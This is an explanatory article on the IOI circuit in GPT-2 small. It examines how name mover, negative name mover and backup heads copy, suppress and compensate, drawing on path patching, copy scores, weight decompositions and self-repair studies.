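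In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the characterisation. They argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, so it can rule out explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves accept. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but still credit the examples with moving the field forward.

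The result of rotating the tiny network gives some support to the objection to the definition. But a search that succeeds even with random weights seems unlikely to reveal what the trained MLP does. This disagreement matters little for the position signal, because the direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect when the part that the name movers don't read is removed.

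## How do the name mover heads copy a name to the output?

The S-inhibition heads write their signal at "to" (END) before the three name movers, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, compute their attention there. The name movers' QK circuits determine how much attention each name gets, and their OV circuits turn attention to a name into a higher logit for that name.

### From attention to logits

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, write out a head's output with its biases included. For a name mover at "to", it is

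$$h_{\text{END}} = \sum_j A_{\text{END},j}\; x_j W_{OV} \;+\; b_V W_O + \tfrac{1}{12}\, b_O$$

The head's value bias is $b_V$, and $b_O$ is the layer's output bias, divided equally among its 12 heads. Since the shares of attention sum to one, the bias terms are the same whichever token the head attends to, so only the first term can carry a name from the prompt.

The final layer normalisation divides the stream at "to" by a single number, $\sigma$. If we treat $\sigma$ as fixed and leave out the biases, the head adds the following to the logit difference:

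$$\sum_j A_{\text{END},j}\, d_j, \qquad d_j = \frac{1}{\sigma}\; x_j W_{OV}\,\left(W_U[\text{IO}] - W_U[\text{S}]\right)^{\top}$$

Here $W_U[\text{IO}]$ and $W_U[\text{S}]$ are the unembedding vectors of the two names, and $d_j$ is what the head would add if it attended only to token $j$. For a head that copies, $d_j$ is positive at "Mary" and negative at both mentions of "John".

To illustrate the sum with invented numbers, suppose that full attention to a name raises that name's logit by 5 and does not change the other name's logit.

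| Token | $d_j$ | Attention before | Attention after | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 5 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 1.50 | 2.75 |
| First "John" | −5 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −1.50 | −0.25 |
| Second "John" | −5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| All other tokens | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 2.00 |

Before the attention shifts, the head's copying favors "John", because the two mentions of "John" together get more attention than "Mary". Moving a quarter of the attention from the first "John" to "Mary" changes the head's contribution from −0.5 to 2.0, even though the OV circuit stays the same. Moving the same amount from a word like "store" would add only half as much, because it would increase support for "Mary" without reducing support for "John".

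### Evidence that the heads copy what they attend to

Wang and colleagues patched the direct path from head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 to the logits, replacing the head's output with its output on a three-name prompt, and the logit difference dropped sharply. On the three-name prompt, a copying head would write an unrelated name that favors neither Mary nor John, so the drop should be close to the head's whole contribution.

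"Direct" is slightly misleading here, because the patched routes could still pass through later MLPs. A head could have a large direct effect by writing something that a later MLP turns into a preference for "Mary". To show that the heads themselves copy names, Wang and colleagues had to examine what the heads attend to and what they write.

The name movers give IO an average of 0.59 of their attention. Head 9.9 is probably above that average, because Merullo and colleagues measured its inhibition score at about 0.7, which is possible only if it gives IO at least 0.7 of its attention. If the two sets of prompts are comparable, the other two name movers give IO little more than half of their attention on average.

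Wang and colleagues then compared attention with output on 500 samples. For each name $N$, they took the attention to that name, adding up S1 and S2 in the case of the subject, and plotted it against the dot product

$$\langle h_{\text{END}},\, W_U[N] \rangle$$

which measures how far the head writes in the direction that raises the name's logit. The correlation was above 0.81, so attention accounts for at least about two thirds of the variation in how strongly the heads write a name.

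Some of the remaining variation could arise because the dot product leaves out the final layer normalisation, which scales each prompt differently. Wang and colleagues tried to approximate that step, but found it complicated and got similar results. Some names may also have stronger representations than others.

The correlation is consistent with copying, but it comes from prompts in which "Mary" usually gets a lot of attention and "John" usually gets little. It seems to cover both names together, and if so, it partly reflects this gap between them. A head that always boosted the right answer, regardless of where it attended, could produce a similar plot. Testing the OV circuit separately from the attention pattern avoids this problem.

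### The copy score

Wang and colleagues tested the OV circuit with what they call the copy score:

1. Take the residual stream at a name token just after the first MLP.
2. Multiply it by the head's OV matrix. The result is what the head would write if all its attention went to that name.
3. Apply the final layer normalisation and the unembedding matrix, as if this output were the whole stream at the end of the model. This gives a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
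4. Check whether the original name is among the five tokens with the highest logits.

The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples that pass the check. All three name movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%.

This is strong evidence about the direction in which the OV circuits write, because GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and a random output would almost never have the right name in its top five. The test also uses no attention patterns, so the heads can't pass it by attending to the right answer.

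The copy score is much weaker evidence of how strongly the heads write to the residual stream. Layer normalisation rescales a head's output before the ranking, so a head with a tiny output could get a perfect score. In the model, that output is added to many others in the stream at "to", so a tiny output would hardly change the logits. We therefore also need the path-patching result, which shows that these three heads write strongly enough to affect the logits noticeably.

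Full attention to one token is also an idealisation. The head puts 0.59 of its attention on IO, so about two fifths goes to other tokens, and the head adds their transformed contents too. Because the sum in the first equation is linear, "Mary" still contributes in proportion to its attention, but the copy score doesn't measure what the other tokens contribute. If their contributions favour "John", they offset some of the benefit of copying "Mary".

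The early input is harder to justify. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 read the stream after nine layers of attention and MLPs, and 10.0 reads it after ten. Starting after the first MLP makes some sense, because it is the only MLP whose removal by itself ruins the task, reversing the sign of the logit difference. But when Wang and colleagues knocked out all the later MLPs at once, the logit difference fell to −1.1. That experiment doesn't show where in the sentence the later MLPs matter, but it is a reason not to assume that the stream at "Mary" stays the same from layer 0 to layer 9. Repeating the copy score with the stream that each name mover actually reads would settle whether the early input is a fair substitute.

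A high score doesn't show that a head copies only names, either. Wang and colleagues tested the heads only on names, so a head that copied every kind of token would score just as high. If the name movers are specialized for names, that may be because of where they attend.

### Why the attention goes to names

At "to", a name mover could attend to any of the 14 tokens in the Mary and John sentence. The S-inhibition signal helps explain why "Mary" gets more attention than "John", but not why either name gets more than "store" or "went".

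Ahmad and colleagues looked for the answer in the QK matrix of head 9.6. They used the singular value decomposition, which Merullo and colleagues had applied to the links between heads, to split the matrix into 64 directions. Each direction adds its own term to the attention score. They then trained a mask, a set of weights between 0 and 1, to find the directions that the model needs on IOI prompts, and inspected some of those with high weights:

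- The seventh direction separates names and objects from actions. It gave names an average score of 3.52, and words such as "went" and "gave" an average of −4.44.
- The 28th direction favours names and gives low scores to words like "the" and "of". It also tends to favour first mentions: in one prompt, the first "Kevin" scored 5.22 and the second 2.07.
- The first direction gives a very high score to the first token of the text, whatever it is.

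The attention formula divides the published scores for the seventh direction by $\sqrt{64} = 8$, so a gap of 7.96 becomes almost exactly 1. By itself, this direction therefore gives an average name about $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times as much attention as an average action word.

The 28th direction could lower attention to the second "John", but it can't separate "Mary" from the first "John", because both are first mentions. The first direction may explain where some of the attention goes when it doesn't go to names. Ahmad and colleagues found directions like it in other heads and on other tasks, so it probably isn't specific to IOI.

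The weight decomposition by Cao and colleagues gives a similar result for head 9.6. In the Mary and John sentence, two components of the query matrix and one of the key matrix contribute most to the head's attention from "to" to "Mary". Cao and colleagues label one query component as prepositions and verbs connected to a person, and the other as contexts around a certain name. The key component is active on names. Deleting these components from the weights moved attention away from "Mary".

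So two different methods suggest that 9.6 has a general tendency to attend to names, especially from words after which a person is likely to be mentioned. The agreement is useful because Ahmad and colleagues chose their directions with a mask trained on IOI prompts, while Cao and colleagues learned their components without reference to the task. But both sets of labels are human summaries of where a direction or component is active, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established the causal role of each direction.

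Neither analysis explains how a name gets a key that identifies it as a name. The other heads in the circuit don't seem to be responsible. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) traces a prediction backwards through GPT-2 small in a single run, dividing the credit at each head among the earlier components that contributed to its queries, keys and values. The paper does this for the three name movers on 100 prompts, which gives 300 cases, and ranks the attention heads from layer 1 onwards.

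On the query side, S-inhibition heads appeared in every case, with a median rank of 1. On the key side, no class of heads in the circuit appeared in even half of the cases, and the best median rank was 10. This fits Wang and colleagues' expectation that the key at IO carries little task-specific information. The "name" part of the key most likely comes from the token embedding and the MLPs at the name's own position, which this ranking of heads leaves out.

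The three name movers don't work independently. On the query side, other name movers appeared among the inputs in 33% of cases, with a median rank of 2. This is the highest rate possible, because 9.6 and 9.9 are in the same layer and only 10.0 can receive another name mover's output. Makelov and colleagues had found the same link with their supervised dictionaries.

Chen and colleagues measure contributions without changing anything in the model, and they stress that a component can contribute a lot without being necessary. This caveat matters less here than it would for a new connection, because the earlier patching experiments support the same conclusion.

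### Copying tokens that aren't names

Wang and colleagues also used the repeated random tokens from the induction tests to measure how far each head's output pointed towards the next token. Most heads in the three name mover classes wrote noticeably along that direction, with the negative name movers writing against it.

Few tokens in such a sequence are names, so the name mover heads seem to copy other tokens too. They probably attend to an earlier copy of the upcoming token and raise its logit, as they do with "Mary". Wang and colleagues conclude that these heads also help predict the next token from context in other situations. They report this for most of the heads taken together, so the result doesn't establish that 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 all behave this way.

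The weights provide weak evidence of the same connection with induction. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested all 28,512 possible query, key and value links between GPT-2's 144 heads and kept 1,051. A standard clustering method then divided the heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five induction heads the study had identified and two of the three name movers, and these heads were grouped together from all ten random starting points.

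Among three heads picked at random from those that aren't induction heads, at least two would land in that community about 8% of the time, so the result is less striking than it sounds. The ten starting points show that the clustering is stable, but they don't make this coincidence less likely.

For ordinary text, the evidence is mostly indirect. The query components Cao and colleagues found in head 9.6 suggest that it attends to earlier names after many prepositions and verbs, not just at the end of a sentence about giving. That would make it useful wherever a text is about to mention a person again.

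### Is there a "Mary" direction?

The copy score treats the OV matrix as a single unit. Splitting it into directions should show in more detail how "Mary" at the input becomes "Mary" at the output. If $\bar{x} = \sum_j A_{\text{END},j}\, x_j$ is the attention-weighted average of the inputs, and the OV matrix has singular values $s_k$ and singular vectors $u_k$ and $v_k$, the name-carrying part of the output is

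$$\bar{x}\, W_{OV} = \sum_k s_k\, (\bar{x}\, u_k)\, v_k^{\top}$$

Each $v_k$ raises some tokens' logits and lowers others' in proportions that depend only on the weights. The prompt determines only the number $\bar{x}\,u_k$, which sets the strength and sign of the effect. Ahmad and colleagues call these fixed effects on the vocabulary "logit receptors".

The receptors they interpret are for pronouns and lie outside the three name mover heads. One, in head 9.7, a backup name mover in the IOI circuit, favours "his" and "he". They tested such directions on sentences like "So David is a really great friend, isn't" by replacing the activations with averages from prompts about the other gender. When the correct pronoun was "he", this changed the average logit difference from 2.53 to −1.10, and 83.5% of the "he" predictions became "she". When it was "she", the difference fell from 2.84 to 1.01,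 and only 4.7% of predictions reversed. They got nearly complete reversals for both pronouns only by also amplifying the effect several times. This shows that OV directions with a clear meaning can steer a prediction, but it doesn't show what the directions in 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 mean.

Cao and colleagues split the OV circuit of head 9.6 into components. At "Mary", the value component they label "female, woman" has the largest estimated effect on the logit difference. It contributes most to two components of the output matrix, suppressing one that predicts a male name and promoting one that predicts a female name.

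The copy score indicates that head 9.6 copies names and not only gender, since a head that wrote only "a woman's name" could hardly put the right name in its top five more than 95% of the time. Taken alone, this result would suggest that 9.6 copies only gender, partly because of the choice of sentence. When the alternatives are "Mary" and "John", anything that favours women ranks highly, as with the pronoun components of head 8.6.

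Cao and colleagues found no component specific to "Mary", and a "Mary" direction may not exist. An OV matrix in GPT-2 small can write in at most 64 independent directions, fewer than the 100 first names in Wang and colleagues' list alone. The names therefore have to share directions, and the head might represent each one as a combination of broader properties, possibly including gender. The masks that Ahmad and colleagues trained are consistent with this, since the name movers keep high weights on several directions at once. Gender can't distinguish the names in a prompt with two women's names, so running the decomposition on such prompts would show which other components do.

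## Why do two heads push against the right answer?

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the logit of "Mary", the right answer, while the name movers raise it. Wang and colleagues found these two heads in the same experiment that identified the name movers. Patching the direct path from either head to the logits sharply increased the logit difference, so both heads normally reduce it.

Wang and colleagues called these two heads negative name movers because they behave like name movers, except that what they write has the opposite sign. At "to" (END), both heads attend to names, and more to "Mary" than to either "John". Wang and colleagues recalculated the copy score with the sign of each head's OV matrix reversed. The original name was then among the top five tokens in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head. So when one of these heads attends fully to a name, that name is almost always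 among the five tokens whose logits it lowers most.

### What the two heads cost

Removing both heads from the isolated circuit raises its logit difference from about 3.1 to 4.07, which makes the odds of "Mary" against "John" about 2.6 times as high. Removing only one has much less effect:

| Removed from the isolated circuit | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Neither | About 3.1 |
| 11.10 | 3.13 |
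| 10.7 | 3.27 |
| Both | 4.07 |

Removing head 11.10 adds 0.80 when head 10.7 is also removed, but only 0.03 when 10.7 is in place, or 0.51 if we use the lower baseline of 2.62 for the intact circuit. The 0.51 is more plausible because path patching found a large direct effect for 11.10. Either way, 11.10 does less when 10.7 is working. Head 10.7 is one layer earlier, so 11.10 can respond to its output.

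### The hedging hypothesis

Wang and colleagues speculated that the two heads help the model hedge. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, so the penalty for a confident mistake is very large.

A simplified case shows when hedging pays. Suppose only two names are possible, the model prefers one of them by a logit difference of $\Delta$, and it is wrong in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. Its average loss is

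$$L = \ln\left(1 + e^{-\Delta}\right) + \varepsilon\,\Delta$$

Lowering $\Delta$ from 4 to 3 raises the first term by 0.03 and lowers the second by $\varepsilon$, so the lower confidence reduces the expected loss only if the model is wrong more than about 3% of the time.

GPT-2 small gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on only 0.7% of IOI prompts, so hedging seems to do more harm than good on them. If hedging is useful, it must help on other kinds of text.

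### Copy suppression, step by step

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, therefore studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, an open reproduction of GPT-2's training data. One of their examples is the phrase "All's fair in love and war". Without 10.7, GPT-2 small completes it as "love and love". They describe what the head does as copy suppression, which has three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text.
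2. This prediction affects the head's query, and the head attends to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. The head's OV circuit lowers the token's logit.

In the Mary and John sentence, name movers 9.6 and 9.9 carry out the first step by writing "Mary" into the stream at "to". (Head 10.0 does the same, but it is in the same layer as 10.7, so 10.7 can't read its output.) If the name movers add $\beta\, W_U[\text{Mary}]$ to the stream, then, leaving out layer normalisation, 10.7's attention score for token $j$ changes by

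$$\frac{\beta}{8}\; W_U[\text{Mary}]\; W_{QK}\; x_j^{\top}$$

In 10.7, this term is largest where token $j$ is "Mary", so the head attends to her name. The OV circuit then changes her logit by roughly

$$A_{\text{END},\,\text{IO}}\;\; x_{\text{IO}}\, W_{OV}\, W_U[\text{Mary}]^{\top}$$

which is negative. A stronger prediction of "Mary" draws more attention to her and lowers her logit further, though not by enough to change the model's answer.

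Head 11.10 then reads the residual stream, which contains the output of all three name movers and of 10.7. Because 10.7 has already weakened the prediction of "Mary", 11.10 attends less to that name. This would explain why removing both heads has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. The heads' dependence on the strength of the prediction is also one way the model compensates for damage, since they suppress less when the name movers are removed.

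On this account, the S-inhibition heads shift the name movers' attention towards "Mary", and the two negative heads respond to the name movers' output, so neither negative head has to detect that "John" was repeated.

### Testing the weights of 10.7

The account makes separate predictions about the head's OV and QK circuits, and McDougall and colleagues tested both on GPT-2's whole vocabulary.

These tests represented each token in the text by the vector that the first MLP outputs when it receives only that token, because later components seem to rely on this vector more than on the original embedding. Deleting the original embedding from the residual stream after the first MLP slightly lowered the model's average loss, from 3.047 to 3.044.

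Multiplying each token's vector by head 10.7's OV matrix and then by the unembedding matrix shows how the head would change the logits if it attended only to that token. For 84.70% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most, and for 98.86% it was in the bottom 5%. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". In real text, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases.

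To test the QK circuit, they used each token's unembedding vector as the query, as if the model were predicting that token, and compared it with the keys of all tokens in the vocabulary. The token's own key scored highest in 95.72% of cases.

A head that simply matches identical tokens might also pass this test, because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. McDougall and colleagues repeated the test with the first-MLP vector as both query and key. The matches were much weaker, so head 10.7 responds more to a token that the model is predicting than to a token at the current position. A duplicate-token head, 3.0, shows the opposite pattern.

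### How much of the head does this explain?

A head can have suitable weights and still spend most of its time on something else. McDougall and colleagues first looked at the 5% of predictions that 10.7 affected most, which accounted for half of its benefit to the model's loss. In a sample of these, 80% met three conditions:

- The model was already predicting a token from the text among its top ten.
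- That token was one of the two that 10.7 attended to most.
- It was also among the ten tokens that 10.7 suppressed most.

They then removed everything except copy suppression from the head's direct effect on the output, across OpenWebText. From the vector that the head moves from each token, they kept only the part that lowers that same token's logit. They also kept only the contributions of the 5% of tokens in the text that the model most strongly predicts at that point, and replaced the other contributions with averages.

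To score the result, they used KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, with zero meaning no difference. If $D_{\text{CS}}$ is the average divergence from the original predictions when only copy suppression remains, and $D_{\text{mean}}$ is the divergence when an average replaces the head's whole direct effect, the share explained is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{CS}}}{D_{\text{mean}}}$$

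This came to 76.9% overall and 88.1% for the 1% of predictions that removing the head affected most. Restricting only what the head writes kept 81.1% of the effect, and restricting only the tokens it reads from kept 95.2%.

Some of the missing effect is probably suppression of related words. When the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but not the top one, the top one was usually a closely related word, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". Keeping only the effect on the attended token discards the effect on these related words.

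The 76.9% figure depends on the measure. Copy suppression explains 82% of the head's effect when measured by average change in loss, but only 45% when measured by the absolute change on each prediction. Parts of the procedure also preserve more than half of the effect of many other late heads, so a score of 50% would have been weak evidence for copy suppression. None of those heads scores as high as head 10.7 on the full test, though.

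The procedure also leaves the head's attention to the selected tokens unchanged. It shows that most of 10.7's effect passes through tokens the model is already predicting, but McDougall and colleagues say they can't predict exactly when the head will suppress a token, or how strongly.

### The weaker case for 11.10

In a post about the paper, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing say head 11.10 performs copy suppression "to a lesser extent". The post appears to apply the 76.9% to both heads, but the paper measured it only for 10.7.

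The better evidence for head 11.10 comes from its interaction with head 10.7. Most of 10.7's effect on ordinary text goes directly to the logits, and up to half of the rest goes through 11.10. When McDougall and colleagues kept that connection intact but removed 10.7's other indirect effects, the loss increased only about half as much as when they removed all of its indirect effects. This is consistent with the two heads suppressing the same predictions one after the other, but the intervention had surprisingly little effect on KL divergence.

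### What draws the heads to "Mary"?

The negative heads could use the S-inhibition signal to find "Mary", as the name movers do, or they could respond to the name movers' prediction. Head 8.6 sends 11.10 the same components it sends to a name mover, but Cao and colleagues did not test whether 11.10 relies on those components to attend to "Mary".

McDougall and colleagues changed what the negative heads receive from the name movers, substituting the name movers' output on three-name prompts. The negative heads' preference for "Mary" almost disappeared. On average, 10.7 gave "Mary" only 0.08 more attention than the first "John", and 11.10 only 0.0006 more. The intervention left the S-inhibition signal in place, so the preference should have survived if the S-inhibition heads steered the negative heads directly. Most of the S-inhibition heads' influence on the negative heads must therefore go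 through the name movers, although the remaining 0.08 could reflect a small direct effect on 10.7.

The experiment removed the name movers' entire output, which may include more than a prediction. McDougall and colleagues therefore split that output into the part along the unembedding vector of "Mary", which raises that token's logit, and the part perpendicular to it. Adding more of the "Mary" part of head 9.9's output to the negative heads' queries increased their attention to "Mary". But the perpendicular part contributed slightly more to the bias in head 10.7's attention toward "Mary" over the first "John".

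The same problem appeared on ordinary text. When head 10.7's attention to each token was allowed to depend only on how strongly the residual stream pointed along that token's unembedding vector, just 25% of the head's effect remained. Including related words, and fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary, raised this to 61%. In most of the worst remaining failures, the head attended most strongly to a capitalised word.

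McDougall and colleagues don't know what the perpendicular part represents. It matters most on the same prompts as the unembedding part, so it probably doesn't belong to a separate task. It might be another representation of the predicted name. If so, these heads could still be responding to the prediction, only part of which is written in the direction that the logits use.

### One instance of a general role

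Much of what head 10.7 suppresses is unrelated to people's names. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", it lowers the logit of a third "Adobe", and the actual next word is "passwords". Kissane and colleagues found the same behaviour with their sparse autoencoders. Some layer 10 features become active because of earlier occurrences of a token and strongly lower that token's logit. Head 10.7 contributes most to these features.

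The head also lowers the logit of the token that induction heads predict on repeated random tokens. McDougall and colleagues scored heads in several models on this effect and on how much they suppress the indirect object on IOI prompts. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores were strongly correlated, and 10.7 ranked first on each. Since random tokens have no givers or recipients, copy suppression explains both results better than a special rule about names.

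"Negative name mover" therefore describes what copy suppression in head 10.7 looks like when the predicted token is a name. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) still lists both heads under the old label, together with the hedging hypothesis, in a reference table for automated researchers. An automated researcher's correct description of 10.7's general behaviour would not match that entry very well.

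In larger models, heads that suppress tokens seem less general than 10.7. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) scored heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B from their weights. In one of these models, the best head scored 0.97 for suppressing names, but no head scored above 0.29 for suppressing arbitrary tokens. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing also report finding no other head as clean as 10.7.

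Suppression can also be spread over many heads. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studied factual questions with several right answers, where a model must avoid repeating its earlier answers. Attention to those answers lowered their logits, but most heads contributed moderately to both promoting and suppressing tokens.

### Heads that suppress the wrong name

GPT-2 medium has a negative head that helps with the task. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found that head 19.1 attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit for "John". It contributes more to the logit difference than any other head in that model. Its queries depend mainly on heads 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9, and mostly different heads direct the ordinary name movers.

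This is hard to reconcile with copy suppression as McDougall and colleagues define it. Several name movers in GPT-2 medium are in layers 14 to 17, so "Mary" should already be the leading prediction in the residual stream by layer 19. A head that attended to the leading prediction would attend to "Mary". Head 19.1 might instead respond to a weaker prediction of "John" left over from earlier layers, but Merullo and colleagues did not test this.

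In another experiment, they gave the model a list of three coloured objects and asked for the colour of one. Head 19.1 put most of its attention on the first token of the text and did very little. When they forced it to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 78.1%. The head can therefore suppress tokens other than names, but on this task it doesn't attend to the right ones unless forced to.

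GPT-2 medium may well have both kinds of negative head. McDougall and colleagues repeated their QK test on all its heads, and the two that stood out most were among the three that push most strongly against the right answer on IOI. Head 19.1 pushes towards the right answer, so it is presumably not one of those two.

### Does copy suppression replace hedging?

Copy suppression describes what head 10.7 does, and hedging is a possible reason for doing it, so both explanations can be right. But a copy-suppressing head can only hedge against overconfidence in words that have already appeared in the text, because it needs an earlier occurrence of a word to attend to.

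McDougall and colleagues found that 10.7 makes the model's predictions less concentrated and less overconfident, while most heads do the opposite. (One sentence in the paper says that removing the head makes the model underconfident, which contradicts this result and is probably a slip.) This supports hedging as an effect of the head, but doesn't show that the head formed for this reason. They discuss two alternatives:

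- Early heads may learn to copy words too readily, because most words become more likely once they have appeared in a text. The negative heads would then form to correct this, and better calibration would be a by-product.
- Because GPT-2 uses one matrix for embedding and unembedding, each token's embedding tends to raise that same token's logit as the next word. The negative heads might form to cancel this. However, McDougall and colleagues also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which use separate matrices, so this can't explain every case.

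Campregher and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, studied heads that help a model state a known fact when the text contradicts it. Strengthening these heads could also suppress correct facts, which suggests that they, too, suppress copied tokens in general, whether true or false.

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes small models in which a suppressing head helps to calibrate a copying head, even though the two work in parallel and the suppressing head can't read the copying head's output. These models only sort lists, but they show that similar suppression can arise without an earlier error to correct.

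Training histories give some support to the idea that suppression corrects early copying. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tested Pythia models on IOI prompts at many points in training. After 2,000 steps, the 160-million-parameter model ranked the right name above the repeated one in only 31.7% of cases. A set of heads was copying the repeated name, and replacing their outputs with averages from prompts without a repetition raised the logit difference by 0.80.

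The head that later suppressed the repeated name most gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John" at that stage. Its attention to that token and its effect on the logit for "John" grew as the model recovered. In three Pythia models, transplanting the mature version of such a head into the early model produced 35 to 68% of the improvement in logit difference that the model had made by the end of training.

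This is the order one would expect if suppression develops to correct copying. But these heads attend to the repeated name and lower its logit, as head 19.1 does in GPT-2 medium, so they are an imperfect guide to heads that suppress the right answer. McDougall and colleagues proposed a more direct test in which researchers find the point in training when a copy-suppressing head forms and examine the predictions it improves most. If most of those predictions have extremely high confidence, that would favour hedging. If the head forms at the same time as other heads begin to copy, that would favour the correction of naive copying.

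## What happens when the name movers are removed?

Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 do more than any others to raise the logit of "Mary" directly. Wang and colleagues knocked out all three together to check that they hadn't missed any similar heads. The logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4.

"Interpretability in the Wild" then repeated path patching to the logits with the three name movers still knocked out. Several heads that had slightly helped the right answer before were now the main contributors. Head 11.10 lowered the logit of "Mary" relative to "John" by less than before, and head 10.7 now raised it.

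This kind of compensation is known as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit when a head is removed, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head normally adds 0.5 to a logit and its removal lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

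### Eight heads under one label

The eight backup name movers, which Wang and colleagues selected with an arbitrary 2% cut-off, behave in quite different ways in the intact model:

- Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 resemble the name movers in what they attend to and what they write.
- Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both names.
- Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and mainly raises the logit of "John".
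- Head 9.7 attends to the second "John". The main text of the paper describes it as copying that name, but the appendix says that it writes negatively.

Two of the eight backups, heads 9.0 and 9.7, can't be responding to the knockout. They are in the same layer as 9.6 and 9.9, and one layer before 10.0, so they never read any name mover's output. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which varies the strength of an intervention on 9.6 and 9.9, leaves these two heads out for this reason. Their output is the same before and after the knockout, so they are better described as weak contributors than as backups.

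To check that each head matters, Wang and colleagues also removed heads from the isolated circuit. Most of their figures fit together as a single sequence of removals:

| Head removed next | Logit difference afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.62 | |
| 9.9 | 2.26 | −0.36 |
| 10.0 | 1.91 | −0.35 |
| 9.6 | 2.11 | +0.20 |
| 10.10 | 1.88 | −0.23 |
| 10.6 | 1.65 | −0.23 |
| 10.2 | 1.49 | −0.16 |
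| 10.1 | 1.37 | −0.12 |
| 11.2 | 0.95 | −0.42 |
| 9.7 | 0.81 | −0.14 |

Removing the three name movers reduces the logit difference by about a fifth in the isolated circuit, compared with 5% in the full model. Some of the compensation in the full model therefore probably comes from heads outside the circuit's 26.

The backup heads matter as a group, but most of them do little individually. In a separate test, removing either 9.0 or 11.9, which aren't in the sequence, caused a drop of only 0.04. The largest drop comes from removing 11.2, even though it favours "John" in the intact model, so its normal behaviour is a poor guide to what it does after the knockout. The output of 9.7 can't change in response to the loss of the name movers. Removing it causes a drop of 0.14, which suggests that the appendix is right, because removing the head should have helped if it copied "John".

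"Backup name mover" is the loosest of the seven labels because it groups heads only by their effect after an intervention. Wang and colleagues say that the exact choice of heads makes little difference to how the circuit behaves. Later studies have mostly kept the list. *ObserverBench* (2026) and *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) both reproduced the backup effect by removing whole groups of heads, but since they used the same eight heads, their results don't show whether each one belongs on the list.

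### When there is nothing left to suppress

Part of the repair follows from copy suppression, in which heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the logit of a name that earlier heads have predicted. After the knockout, the effect unfolds in this order:

1. The stream at "to" no longer contains what 9.6 and 9.9 wrote about "Mary".
2. Without that prediction, 10.7 attends to "Mary" less and so lowers her logit less.
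3. The same happens in head 11.10, which has also lost the output of 10.0.
4. The model loses the name movers' support for "Mary", but also much of the opposition which that support had triggered. The logit difference falls by less than the name movers had contributed.

Rushing and Nanda give a simple example of this arithmetic. Suppose an early component adds $x$ to a logit, and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$, even if no other component takes over the early one's role.

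This account doesn't fully explain why 10.7 turned positive, because the end of suppression should only bring its effect to zero. One possible reason is that 10.7 still suppresses whichever names it attends to. If $A$ is its attention to each name and $c$ the strength of suppression, its contribution to the logit difference is roughly

$$-c\left(A_{\text{IO}} - A_{\text{S1}} - A_{\text{S2}}\right)$$

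McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 attends almost equally to "Mary" and the first "John" when it gets no input from the name movers. The terms for those two tokens then almost cancel, and any attention to the second "John" makes the total more positive.

To find out how much of the repair comes from the negative heads, McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's contribution to the logit difference before the knockout, $x_c$, with its contribution afterwards, $y_c$. A head's share of the repair is

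$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

where the sum runs over everything downstream of the name movers. The shares of 10.7 and 11.10 add up to 39%. This is a share of the compensation, not of what the name movers had contributed. McDougall and colleagues attribute almost all of it to copy suppression because their other experiments show that the name movers control where these two heads attend on IOI prompts. It is slightly unclear what they removed, since the text mentions all three name movers and a figure caption mentions only those in layer 9.

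*Mechanistic Tomography* provides evidence that this link is important. It measured 240 combinations of removed heads on 256 pairs of names, and the interaction between the name movers and the negative heads ranked first, though all the prompts used one template.

### Heads that hold back

The remaining 61% needs another explanation. According to McDougall and colleagues, the backup heads respond to the name movers in the opposite way from the negative heads. A backup head attends less to a name that the name movers have copied, and raises the logit of any name it attends to. Removing the name movers therefore lets it attend more to "Mary" and copy that name.

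The evidence comes partly from the weights. For each of 141 names, McDougall and colleagues calculated what a name mover would write after attending to that name, and used the result as a later head's query. They then ranked the keys of all 141 names by how well they matched the query. The copied name tended to rank near the bottom for the backup heads and near the top for the negative heads.

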